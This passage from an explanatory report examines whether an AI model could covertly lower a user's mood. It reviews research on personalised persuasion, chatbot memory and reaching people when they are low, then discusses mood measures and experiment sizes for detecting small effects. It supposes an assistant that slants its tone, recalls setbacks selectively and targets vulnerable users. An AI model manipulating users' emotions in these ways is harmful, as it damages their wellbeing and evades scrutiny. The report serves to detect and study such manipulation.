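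If the assistant shifts such a belief by 0.17 SD, as in the social media pilot, and each SD of belief changes her mood by 0.3 SD (an assumed figure), her mood would fall by roughly 0.05 SD (0.17 × 0.3). That is near the top of the range from the feed experiments. Repetition could make the shift in belief larger, and her own experience could make it smaller.

Ana would probably find gloom harder to notice than a political argument. Someone who suspects the UBI chatbot can point to the sentence where it changed the subject to basic income and check whether it does so again next week, but a slightly darker description of a bad day at work has no such sentence to point to. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people likewise mentioned hidden motives less often in personal dilemmas than in financial ones, where they could compare prices and products.

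## How much personalisation adds

In the largest persuasion experiments, tailoring an argument to the listener added less than a point on a 100-point scale. This gives little support to the idea that Ana's assistant has more influence over her than a stranger would because it knows about her manager, her knee and last month's setback. But personalisation can mean several things. A system can fit its wording to a stable trait, such as how sociable Ana is. It can respond to her current state, for instance by being gloomier on evenings when she is already low. It can remember earlier conversations. It can also choose whom to influence, and leave most users alone. Nearly all the experiments concern stable traits, and most measured purchases or opinions.

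### Matching a message to a personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known field experiment, in which the researchers ran Facebook ads for a British beauty retailer. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a stand-in. In a database of personality tests, users who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted and users who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted. For a week, women in both audiences saw ads written either for extraverts or for introverts.

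The ads reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an ad that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched ad (about 15 in 100,000 compared with 10). Matching made no difference to how many people clicked. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads led to 1.31 times as many installations, but the whole gain came from people low in openness, who prefer the familiar to the new. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after a matched ad, though that difference could be chance.

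Only the third campaign compared a tailored ad with the advertiser's usual one. It promoted a puzzle game to players of similar games, who tended to be introverts. The usual ad promised intense action, and the tailored one suggested a puzzle to wind down with. The tailored ad raised the odds of installing the game by a factor of 1.15, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A common approximation converts such a ratio into Cohen's d:

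d ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio)

This gives about 0.24 for the beauty ads and 0.08 for the game. Both figures are rough because the formula assumes that people's willingness to buy follows a particular bell-like curve, and because very few people bought anything.

Eckles and colleagues objected that the groups were not properly randomised. Facebook's software shows each ad to the people it expects to respond, so the women who saw a matched ad may have differed in other ways from those who saw a mismatched one. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that this can bias the results of field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their own.

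The pattern of purchases is some evidence for a real matching effect. Each beauty ad sold better to its intended audience than to the other one. If the software had merely found keener shoppers for one of the ads, that ad would have sold better in both audiences. To imitate a matching effect, the software would have had to find keener shoppers for each ad within its intended audience. That is harder, though software built to pair ads with people might manage it. The puzzle game campaign lacks this protection because it had one audience and two ads, so any difference in who saw each ad directly affects the result.

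Later evidence confirms that uneven audiences are common. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare versions of a campaign, and found clear differences between the audiences for each version. They found no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 Lift tests, which compare people eligible for an ad with a randomly chosen group who don't get it. It is still unknown how much of the factor of 1.54 comes from uneven audiences. When a company presents a comparison of two versions of an assistant, readers should ask how it decided which users got which version.

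Language models have since made tailored messages very easy to write. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies of messages written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT, with 1,788 participants in total. The studies tested 33 effects of matching a message to its reader, of which 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Most of these tests measured whether, for example, extraverts had a stronger preference than introverts for the ad written for extraverts. This does not show that a tailored ad worked better than an ordinary one.

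The last study did make that comparison. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad based on their most pronounced trait, which personality tests had measured six to nine months earlier. People rated the personalised ad for a weekend in Rome as more persuasive than a generic one (d = 0.16) and would have paid $58 more for the trip (d = 0.19). For a pair of Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.08 and 0.10 and could have been chance. Perhaps a holiday offers more to personalise than a pair of sneakers.

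Even these modest figures may overstate how well the method works, since nobody in the study spent any money. In a preregistered study of 320 people, each of whom saw only one version of each message, matched messages got better ratings but did not significantly change how much people said they would pay or donate.

### Better than what?

Much of the disagreement about personalisation comes from comparing it with different things. Imagine an audience made up equally of cautious and adventurous people, and two messages that change their support for a policy by these amounts:

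| | Cautious people | Adventurous people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 8 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Message B | 3 points | 6 points | 4.5 points |

Matching means sending A to the cautious and B to the adventurous, which changes support by 7 points on average compared with sending no message. That is 3.5 points better than sending everyone the wrong message and 1.75 better than choosing at random, but only 1 point better than sending everyone A. If A worked better than B on both groups, matching would add nothing, because everyone would get A anyway. So the benefit depends on people reacting differently enough to change which message is best for them, and much research on political messages finds that people react in broadly similar ways.

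Real results shift in the same way. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some people got a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as age, occupation and party. Others got a message tailored to false information about them, an untailored message, or no message.

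Compared with no message, tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points, messages tailored to false personal details by 3.12, and generic messages by 6.20. Someone could cite the 4.83 points as evidence that microtargeting works, or the 1.71-point gap between true and false details as evidence that the details matter, though chance could explain that gap. Tailored messages raised support by 1.37 points less than generic ones, which could also be chance. Giving the model more facts about a person did not help significantly either.

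The researchers called the generic message the "best message", but GPT-4 had written it without information about the reader, and no trial had shown it to be the best of several. A message that had won such a trial would be even harder to beat. The model may have written to a stereotype, which could explain the weak result. It may be able to predict roughly what a typical older Republican thinks, but not what a particular one thinks. Hackenburg and Margetts agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their experiment doesn't prove personalisation ineffective, since it tested one model and one way of instructing it.

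Tappin and colleagues (2023) had found a clearer benefit from targeting. Hackenburg and Margetts, who call that study the most extensive evaluation up to then, report that targeting by demographic and political attributes significantly outperformed untargeted strategies, but that the advantage depended on the issue.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) compared political ads that matched people's openness more closely with ads that matched it less closely. British participants rated ten ads for persuasiveness on a five-point scale and took a test of openness. In two studies of real Facebook ads, each standard deviation of mismatch between a person's openness and an ad's appeal to open people lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. The drop was 0.03 points for ads rewritten by ChatGPT and 0.01 points, which could be chance, for ads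 rewritten by GPT-3. These effects are tiny for any one reader, but the researchers calculate that removing a typical mismatch would move about 2,500 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the scale. Those people would find the ad persuasive, but some of them would not have changed their minds.

Simchon and colleagues also cite a 2022 review of 702 experimental tests in which fitting messages to people's characteristics had an average effect of r = 0.17. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a d of about 0.35, a larger effect than most of the AI experiments have found.

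Personal information might be more useful for persuasion in a conversation than in a single message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, in a ten-minute written debate. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in half the debates the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

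People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without that information. This difference combines the effect of replacing a human with an AI and the effect of giving the opponent information, though many readers attributed it all to personalisation. Even without the information, GPT-4 had 22% higher odds of increasing agreement than humans did, but this difference was not statistically significant. Humans did no better with the information than without it.

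Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information isolates the effect of personalisation. The original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026 the researchers found an error in that calculation, and Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) puts the gain in odds at 49% (95% confidence interval −3% to 128%, P = 0.07). By the approximation above, d is about 0.22, with a range from roughly zero to 0.45, so the debates are consistent with personalisation adding anything from nothing to a substantial amount. The much larger persuasion experiments found only a tiny gain, which makes the lower half of that range more likely for political opinions.

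| Study | Personalised message compared with | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Ad for the opposite personality | Purchases | 1.54 times as many |
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Advertiser's usual ad | Installations | 1.15 times the odds |
| Matz and colleagues, 2024 | Generic ad | Rated persuasiveness | +0.16 SD for a trip; +0.08 for sneakers, uncertain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | No message | Support for a policy | +4.8 points |
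| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic message | Support for a policy | −1.4 points, uncertain |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human opponent without information | Agreement with opponent | 81% higher odds |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | GPT-4 without information | Agreement with opponent | 49% higher odds, uncertain |

Telling people about the tailoring seems to change little. Matz and colleagues told some participants in 2024 that an AI had written the iPhone ads to suit different personalities, and those participants still preferred the ads that matched their own personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a pilot in which a pop-up warning did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of targeted political ads, followed by three studies in which warnings did not eliminate the advantage of targeting.

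None of these experiments measured mood. If matching a slanted feed to a trait made it 50% more powerful, which is generous given the comparisons with generic messages, the top of the range from the feed experiments would rise from 0.06 to 0.09 SD. That would matter across a large population, but it would take much better evidence to show that an assistant had transformed someone's mood because it knew their personality.

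### Remembering earlier conversations

Ana's assistant works from notes on what she has told it, which are more specific than a personality test and possibly more useful. Kirk and colleagues tested this kind of memory in their four-week trial of warmer and colder models, giving 999 people a model with memory and 997 a model without. After each conversation, a second model summarised the person's circumstances, preferences and emotions, and the advice they had received. From the second day, the chatbot with memory received these summaries and an instruction to use them.

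Participants noticed when the AI had memory. On a 100-point scale of whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, their ratings averaged 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after the month, and it did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful. For the health outcomes, the paper reports only P values, all above 0.5. If the memory comparison was about as precise as the one between personal and policy topics, which also split the participants in half, the result rules out a change in emotional health of more than about 0.07 SD in either direction.

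Memory slightly changed how people saw the chatbot. They rated it 3 points closer to a friend than a tool, and 4.5 points more conscious-seeming. Even without memory, people with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13 points more personalised than other people rated theirs. Because a warm manner can create the same impression as memory, Ana's feeling that the assistant knows her is poor evidence of what it has stored.

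The trial shows that memory used in an ordinary, helpful way does not by itself change wellbeing much in a month. It does not settle what memory would do in Ana's case, because nobody had instructed the trial's chatbot to recall setbacks and pass over recoveries. In her case, memory would supply the material, but any large effect on her wellbeing would have to come from the slant in what the chatbot recalled. An investigator should therefore look at which memories the assistant brings up, since merely having a memory is a weak ground for suspicion.

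### Reaching people when they are low

In 2017, the technology site Ars Technica ran a headline about a report that Facebook had helped advertisers target teenagers who felt "worthless". According to a more cautious account by Simchon and colleagues, Facebook has technology that can identify vulnerable teenagers when they feel worthless or insecure, but it ostensibly never offered this to advertisers and used it only experimentally.

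Whether Facebook sold such targeting matters a great deal for judging the company, but less for estimating the targeting's effect. Being able to recognise that a teenager feels insecure does not show that adverts influence them more strongly at that moment, and an advertising company's sales claim would not show it either.

None of the experiments on tailored messages described here measured people's feelings and then adapted the message to their feelings. The tailored ad for the puzzle game opened by asking about a hard day, but it went to people the researchers had classed as introverts, whatever their day had been like. In the short conversations about happiness, GPT-4's tone followed the user's, but the researchers did not compare this with a chatbot that ignored the user's mood.

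Suppose Ana's assistant targets her state by being gloomy only on evenings when her mood is more than one SD below its usual level. If her moods follow a bell curve, that is about 16 evenings in 100. If she were equally responsive on all evenings, this would lower her average mood by only about a sixth as much as being gloomy every evening would. To match that daily effect, she would have to be about six times as responsive on low evenings. A tipping point in recovery could in theory produce such a difference, but the diary studies offered only modest support for one.

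An average may also be the wrong measure here. One push on a very bad evening could affect Ana's life more than the same push spread over a month, even if it barely changed her monthly average.

State targeting also makes its effects easy to misjudge. If nothing intervenes, someone who is 1.5 SD below their usual mood today will, with a carry-over of 0.3, be only about 0.45 SD below it tomorrow. Their mood will therefore usually improve after a message sent at a low moment, even if the message slowed the recovery. A company could show in good faith that its users felt better the day after these conversations. Measuring the effect requires comparing them with users who were equally low and got an ordinary reply.

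### Choosing whom to influence

A system might instead target very few people and use the same gloomy tone with all of them. It would need some way to tell who will respond, but no skill at tailoring messages.

There is little evidence that anyone can use ordinary data to identify people who are especially susceptible to tailored messages. Hackenburg and Margetts found that these messages persuaded people aged 46 and over significantly more than younger people, but found no significant differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. With that many comparisons, the age difference could have arisen by chance, so it needs further testing.

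Selecting people can also look like influencing them. In the 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which each person saw one version of an ad, extraverts were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever ad they saw. A seller who advertised only to extraverts would get higher offers even if the ads changed no one's mind. Similarly, if an assistant gave its gloomiest replies to users who were already unhappy, gloomy replies and low mood would be strongly linked in its records even if the replies had no effect.

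Still, a strong effect on a few people is the case in which averages mislead most. Suppose an assistant lowers the mood of 2% of its users by 0.5 SD and does nothing to the rest. The average change is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.01 SD

A drop of half an SD is far larger than any effect on general mood in the feed experiments, but averaged over everyone it is only a sixth of the largest of those effects. The four-week chatbot trial could easily have missed it. If 2% of the 1,820 people who finished were this sensitive, those 36 or so people would have shifted the average by about 0.01 SD, well inside the interval of 0.05 SD either way.

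Among a million users, 2% is 20,000 people. If their moods follow a bell curve, each of them would have days more than two standard deviations below their usual mood almost three times as often as before. The other 980,000 could truthfully report that the assistant had done nothing to them.

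## Choosing a measure of mood

The experiments on feeds and chatbots suggest that the average shift in general mood to look for is no more than about 0.06 SD, though a few people may shift more. A measure can miss a shift this small if its scores are noisy (low reliability), or show a shift that isn't there if it responds to something other than mood (low validity). An investigator can ask people how they feel at random moments, give them questionnaires, infer their feelings from what they write, or track what they do. Text is the most convenient source because a provider already has it for every user, but it is also the easiest to misread.

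### What noise does to a small shift

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores (the SD squared) that comes from real differences and not from error. Suppose people's true moods have an SD of 15 points, and an assistant lowers the average by 0.05 SD, or 0.75 points. With a reliability of 0.5, error adds as much variance as the true moods do, so the observed SD is √(225 + 225), or 21.2 points. Random errors are as often too high as too low, so the average still falls by 0.75 points, but against a wider spread:

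observed shift = true shift × √reliability = 0.05 × √0.5 ≈ 0.035 SD

An experiment would need about twice as many people to detect the shift. Asking each person more often and averaging their answers reduces the number needed. If one answer has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k answers has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The average of four answers, each with a reliability of 0.5, has a reliability of 0.8, and the shift then appears as about 0.045 SD.

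More data cannot make an invalid measure of mood valid. If a measure partly reflects how politely people write, data from a million users will make the estimate more precise, but it will still mix mood with politeness.

### Asking at random moments

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day or week to say how they feel at that moment, for example on a slider from 0 to 100. They don't have to remember how they felt, and prompts at random times cover ordinary hours as well as memorable ones. The prompts should not come right after a conversation with the chatbot. In the X experiment, ratings inside the feed showed clear effects on anger and sadness, but a survey the next day did not.

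A single rating is a noisy measure of someone's usual mood. In *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity*, a small study of patients with depression, between 26% and 60% of the variance in repeated ratings came from differences between people, and the rest came from changes within each person. The share from differences between people is the reliability of one rating as a measure of usual mood. If that reliability is 0.40, twelve ratings over a month have a combined reliability of about 0.89.

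Missed prompts can distort results more than noise does, because people don't miss them at random. Suppose Ana ignores every prompt that comes when her mood is below 45, one SD under her usual 60. Her remaining ratings will average about 64. If the assistant then lowers her true average by three points, her recorded average will fall by only 1.8, because more of her bad moments go unrecorded. A difference in response rates between groups, as in the Mexican app trial, is a warning sign of this bias.

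Asking people about their mood can also affect them. Someone who rates her mood every day may pay more attention to it, or start to wonder what the assistant is doing to it. In an experiment, both groups get the same prompts, so comparing them cancels out much of this effect, but the participants may still be more alert than ordinary users. Prompting some people only in the final week would show how much the earlier prompts affected the others.

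Answers can become automatic too. Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, followed 11 employees of a Japanese electronics company for six months. One rated the day's happiness 8 out of 10 in all 18 of their reports. A slow change in what the numbers mean is harder to spot than ratings that never vary. If Ana gets used to feeling flat, she may start rating that feeling 60. Concrete questions, such as how many friends she saw this week, could reveal this change if the answers worsen while her ratings stay the same.

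### Questionnaires

Questionnaires cover more than a single rating can, and most include several questions on the same subject, so errors in individual answers partly cancel out. The four-month test of new feed rankings used the World Health Organization's WHO-5, which measures wellbeing. Another questionnaire, the PHQ-9, measures symptoms of depression.

| Questionnaire | Content | Recall period | Range | Change usually treated as meaningful |
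|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Five statements about feeling well | Two weeks | 0 to 100 | About 10 points |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression | Two weeks | 0 to 27 | About 5 points |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Twenty questions about feeling alone or left out | None stated | 20 to 80 | No agreed figure |

The reliability of all three is usually above 0.8, so a true shift of 0.05 SD would appear as at least 0.045 SD. The figures for meaningful change apply to one person and should not be used to judge a group average. WHO-5 scores often have an SD of around 20, so a shift of 0.06 SD is 1.2 points. That is far below the 10 points that would be meaningful for one person, but it could still mean that more people had dropped by at least 10 points, so an investigator should also count those people in each group.

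When people recall the past two weeks, their present mood and the most striking days tend to influence their answers. A WHO-5 given after one week of gloomier replies also covers the week before those replies began. In the general population, the PHQ-9 can also miss a loss of cheerfulness that brings no symptoms, because many healthy people already score close to zero and would stay there. A cluster of scores at the bottom of the scale shows this problem.

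Scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the system. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, gave students a 30-day mindfulness course through plain web pages, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot with structured exercises. Among the 42 who finished, difficulty in managing emotions fell significantly overall, but no more in one group than in another. A company that had tested only its chatbot could have attributed the improvement to it.

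Mitchell and colleagues describe newer questionnaires that measure compulsive chatbot use and emotional attachment to chatbots. These are useful additions, but someone can become attached to a chatbot without any change in mood.

### Counting emotion words

The simplest way to infer feelings from text is to count positive and negative words, as the Facebook experiment did. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) checked this method against experience sampling, in which people report their feelings throughout the day. Across four studies of young adults, they found that these reports and the emotion words in the same people's Facebook posts did not predict each other.

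When the researchers simulated larger numbers of observations, the relationship became statistically significant, but in three of the six models it was in the wrong direction. A provider with millions of users could therefore find a highly significant result and conclude the opposite of what is true. Judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently predict how people felt, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

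Emotion words can be a poor measure of mood. *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) describes a study that took 1,579 measurements of emotion words in recorded everyday speech and found them unrelated to the speakers' reported mood at the time. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 between emotion words and emotional states across 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, so the words explained at most 4% of the variance.

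One reason is that people choose when to write and what to write about. In *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, Facebook posts about chores were 0.30 SD more positive than average. But when other researchers asked people how they felt while doing chores, the answers were 0.21 SD below average. People may prefer to post about a chore after finishing it.

### Language models as mood raters

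Language models can take account of context, as the human judges did. To assess them, we must separate two kinds of correlation. A correlation between people shows whether those who write more gloomily also have a lower usual mood. A correlation within a person shows whether Ana writes more gloomily on the days when she feels worse. The second matters for detecting slow manipulation, which is a change within a person. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) points out that a single pooled score rewards a model for memorising each person's usual level, even if it cannot follow their changes from day to day.

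In *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026) showed how correlations between people and within a person can differ, using 1,737 entries in which 91 people described their feelings and rated their own valence. A moving average that used no text had a correlation of 0.84 between people, higher than that of any model that used the text, but its correlation within a person was slightly below zero.

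| Study | Material | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and colleagues, text only | Written descriptions of feelings | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Noor and colleagues, no text | Moving average | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| Ringwald and colleagues, negative feelings | One-minute spoken diaries | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Ringwald and colleagues, average of five scales | One-minute spoken diaries | 0.42 | 0.28 |
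| Hayashi and colleagues, Llama model | Daily work reports | Not reported | −0.05 to 0.81, by person |

The diaries come from *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). For about two weeks, 108 adults recorded the most significant event of each day, and six language models scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological difficulty. When comparing people, the average correlation was 0.42, about as high as the agreement between a person's own ratings and those of friends, relatives or clinicians. The models were worse at tracking day-to-day changes.

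A more capable model may not help much. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5 on the same collection of entries as Noor and colleagues and got a pooled correlation of 0.67 for valence. The far smaller text-only model reached 0.66, though it was trained on such entries. This suggests that accuracy is limited largely by what people put into words and how they use the rating scale. One participant wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and rated their valence at the exact middle of the scale. A model given no information about the writer predicted the top score, while one given the writer's earlier ratings predicted the middle. But a model that relies on earlier ratings may keep predicting the middle after the person's mood has changed.

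All these people were writing or talking about their day or their feelings because a researcher had asked them to. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet reveals much less about how they feel. The phone study *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, which predates today's models, could predict at most 10% of the variation in momentary emotions from language, and almost none from typed text. A correlation of 0.58 is therefore closer to the most we could expect from chatbot logs than to a typical value. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that scores inferred from text without proper validation are only weak, context-dependent approximations.

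Some of a model's errors can be detected only in people who also rate their own mood. In the Japanese study, the model tracked one employee's mood closely (0.81) but not that of another (−0.05), who often used the stock phrase "A nice day that...". Models also tend to miss extreme moods. Noor and colleagues found the largest errors for strongly negative feelings, because the predictions stayed too close to the middle, so a few users in serious distress could look only mildly unhappy.

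Two text measures with the same name may also give different results. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared a language model's daily scores with word counts and reported a correlation of 0.63 for positive emotion but only 0.08 for anxiety. Anyone who reports that users' anxiety has risen should say which tool they used and whether a second one shows the same rise.

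### When users copy the chatbot's tone

Chatbot logs have a further problem, because the system under investigation influences what users write. People adapt to each other's wording in conversation. If Ana's assistant calls her day exhausting, she may reply "yes, exhausting" without feeling any more tired. If it asks about last month's setback, she will write about the setback. In the short happiness conversations with GPT-4, users' tone tended to follow the chatbot's.

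Suppose Ana's mood falls by 0.05 SD. If the correlation between her text and her mood is 0.58, and the text changes only because of her mood, its tone will fall by about 0.03 SD (0.58 × 0.05). If copying the assistant lowers the tone by another 0.05 SD, the total fall is 0.08 SD. An investigator who divides this by 0.58 will conclude that her mood fell by 0.14 SD, almost three times the true drop. If her mood had not changed at all, the copying alone would look like a drop of 0.09 SD. If Ana instead argues with the assistant's gloom ("it wasn't that bad"), her text may brighten while her mood falls.

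In the mindfulness trial, students' text became much more positive than their reported mood did. Ye and colleagues used software to score each student's first and last messages in a session, and asked students to rate their mood before and after it. On scales of 0 to 10, the text became 4.3 points more positive with the structured chatbot and 1.6 with the ordinary one (d = 0.99). Reported mood rose by only 0.6 and 0.1 points, and this difference between the chatbots could be due to chance (d = 0.49, p = 0.23). Human raters largely agreed with the software's scores, so the change in the text was real.

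The trial did not test whether students were copying the chatbot. Their last messages may have been cheerful because an exercise called for a constructive answer. The trial also does not show that mood stayed the same, since only 27 students used the two chatbots and they rated their mood on a scale of five faces, which is too coarse to measure small changes. But a company with only the text would have inferred a large emotional benefit that the students' own ratings did not confirm.

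To check for copying, an investigator can look at the first message of each session, which the user writes before the assistant has said anything that day. If the tone differs between groups later in the conversation but not in these opening messages, the likely cause is copying or the choice of topic. This check is imperfect because a user may return to yesterday's subject or habitually use phrasing learned from the assistant. Text that people write elsewhere, or ratings they give outside the chatbot, would be better.

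### Behaviour

Sleep, time spent with an app and contact with other people can show changes that users do not report. They can also show how an effect might last, as sleep and habits did in the Mexican trial. But the same behaviour can have several causes. Ana may talk to her assistant for longer because she enjoys it, because she is lonely, or because it has become worse at answering her questions.

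How much people use a chatbot is an especially poor measure of their mood, so a company that reports heavy use has not shown that its users are well. In the mindfulness trial, students with the structured chatbot met the target of four practice sessions in 71% of weeks, compared with 42% for the ordinary chatbot, but their reported mood did not differ significantly.

Sleep and social contact are more closely related to mood, but phones record them badly. If someone leaves their phone in the kitchen, they can appear to be asleep, and a count of messages misses dinner with a friend. Comparing the phone's estimates with a week of the person's own notes will expose such errors. A sudden change for all users on the day of a redesign or a public holiday also suggests a cause other than mood.

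The number of entries each user writes should be counted separately, because if the unhappiest users write less, the average tone of the remaining text may improve. Several of the Japanese employees wrote fewer reports in the later months, and one of them repeatedly rated their happiness at zero while their entries became uniform.

### A practical combination

For an assistant like Ana's, a reasonable set of measures is one short valence question at random times, one validated questionnaire a month, and text as a supplement. The question could be "How do you feel right now?", answered on a slider from 0 to 100 about three times a week. It should arrive by text message or in a separate app, so that the assistant neither asks it nor sees the answer.

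The WHO-5 suits the monthly questionnaire. It takes a minute, covers positive feelings as well as their absence, and has a recall period short enough that monthly answers do not overlap. A loneliness scale would be a useful addition if the assistant is suspected of drawing people away from their friends.

For text, the investigator should score opening messages separately and use the same version of the language model throughout, since an update could shift the scores. Some users should provide both text and ratings, so that the investigator can calculate the correlation within each person. If the tone of the text falls but the ratings do not, copying is a more likely explanation than a change in mood. If only the ratings fall, they may still be accurate, because people can feel worse without writing differently.

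## Designing an experiment that can find a small shift

A good measure of mood can show that the users of one assistant feel worse than the users of another, but not why. To learn whether the assistant is responsible, an investigator must decide at random who gets which version. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the outcome and the smallest shift that would matter, before collecting any data.
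2. Randomly assign users to versions of the assistant.
3. Keep a holdout group, who do not receive the change, for months.
4. Measure mood outside the product.
5. Keep following people after the exposure ends.

### The smallest shift of concern

In medicine, researchers often ask patients what counts as a meaningful change. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with back pain start to call themselves "slightly better" when their pain falls by about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. This approach suits a treatment for one person, but for an assistant with millions of users, it makes more sense to start from the number of people affected. For example, an average drop of 0.03 SD puts about 1,600 more people in every million far below their usual mood on a given day.

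*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect when neither theory nor practice supplies a threshold. This is practical for a psychology laboratory, but a company could raise its own threshold for harm by recruiting fewer people, so someone else should choose the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 SD would be reasonable, since the feed experiments found average effects of up to about 0.06 SD.

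### How many people it takes

Chance makes two groups differ even when both versions have the same effect. With n people in each group, the typical size of this chance difference, the standard error, is √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce 5 times in 100. They also usually want 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. For that, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 SD below its centre. So

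d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²

| Shift to detect | People per group | With a baseline measure correlated 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 32 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 80,000 |

The last column shows the benefit of measuring everyone's mood before the experiment starts. If the earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, they account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the later scores. Only the remaining 51% acts as noise, so the experiment needs about half as many people.

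Velez and colleagues gained even more from this in their test of covert arguments about basic income. They had up to six earlier measures of each person's opinion and sorted people into blocks of 20 with similar opinions and habits before randomising within each block. Their standard error was 0.018 SD, about half of what the number of participants alone would give, which is equivalent to quadrupling the sample. Moods vary more from week to week than opinions do, so a mood experiment would probably gain less.

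Baseline scores also let researchers correct for chance differences between the groups. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the people assigned to leave Facebook started in a worse emotional state than the control group. Without an adjustment for this, the benefit of leaving would have looked too small.

The table also shows that an experiment can be much smaller if the investigator knows who is vulnerable. Take the earlier example of an assistant that lowers the mood of 2% of its users by 0.5 SD, and the overall average by only 0.01 SD. The experiment needs 63 people per group if the investigator can identify those users in advance, and 157,000 per group otherwise. Even a rough way of identifying them helps. If only half of the people selected were sensitive, the average shift among them would be 0.25 SD, and about 250 per group would be enough. The investigator must select these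 people before seeing the results.

### Why Ana cannot find out alone

Ana might hope to answer the question from a diary, by rating her mood every day before and after she starts using the assistant. Suppose it lowers her average by 0.2 SD, or three points. If her ratings were independent of one another, she would need about 390 days in each period. But part of each day's mood carries over to the next, so each new rating tells her less. With a carry-over of c, the number of days grows by a factor of (1 + c)/(1 − c). For a carry-over of 0.3, this gives

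390 × 1.3/0.7 ≈ 730 days

She would need about two years of ratings from before she started using the assistant and two years from after. With only three months on each side, she could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.57 SD (8.5 points) or more.

Four years of ratings would still not settle the matter, because they would compare two periods of Ana's life. In that time she might change jobs, recover from the knee injury or lose a parent. She could avoid this problem by having someone randomly assign her each week to the suspected assistant or a neutral one, without telling her which. That would still take more than three years and would miss any effect that takes months to build up. An experiment on thousands of people works because their individual ups and downs largely cancel out.

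### Holdouts that last for months

Companies already have the tools for such experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. The experts focused mainly on how often people use a ranked feed, but they note that a similar problem may arise when a company changes a chatbot's model or instructions.

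Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group, a random 0.5% of users who are assigned when they open an account and see almost no adverts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024) to find out whether adverts make Facebook less valuable to people. They surveyed 13,449 people from the holdout group and 39,717 others, and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month.

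A holdout can be a small share of users. If the comparison group is much larger, almost all the chance error comes from the holdout, which then needs about 7.85/d² people, half the figure in the table. About 3,100 people would be enough to detect a shift of 0.05 SD. They must all answer questions about their mood, though, so if few people respond to surveys, the company needs a much larger holdout.

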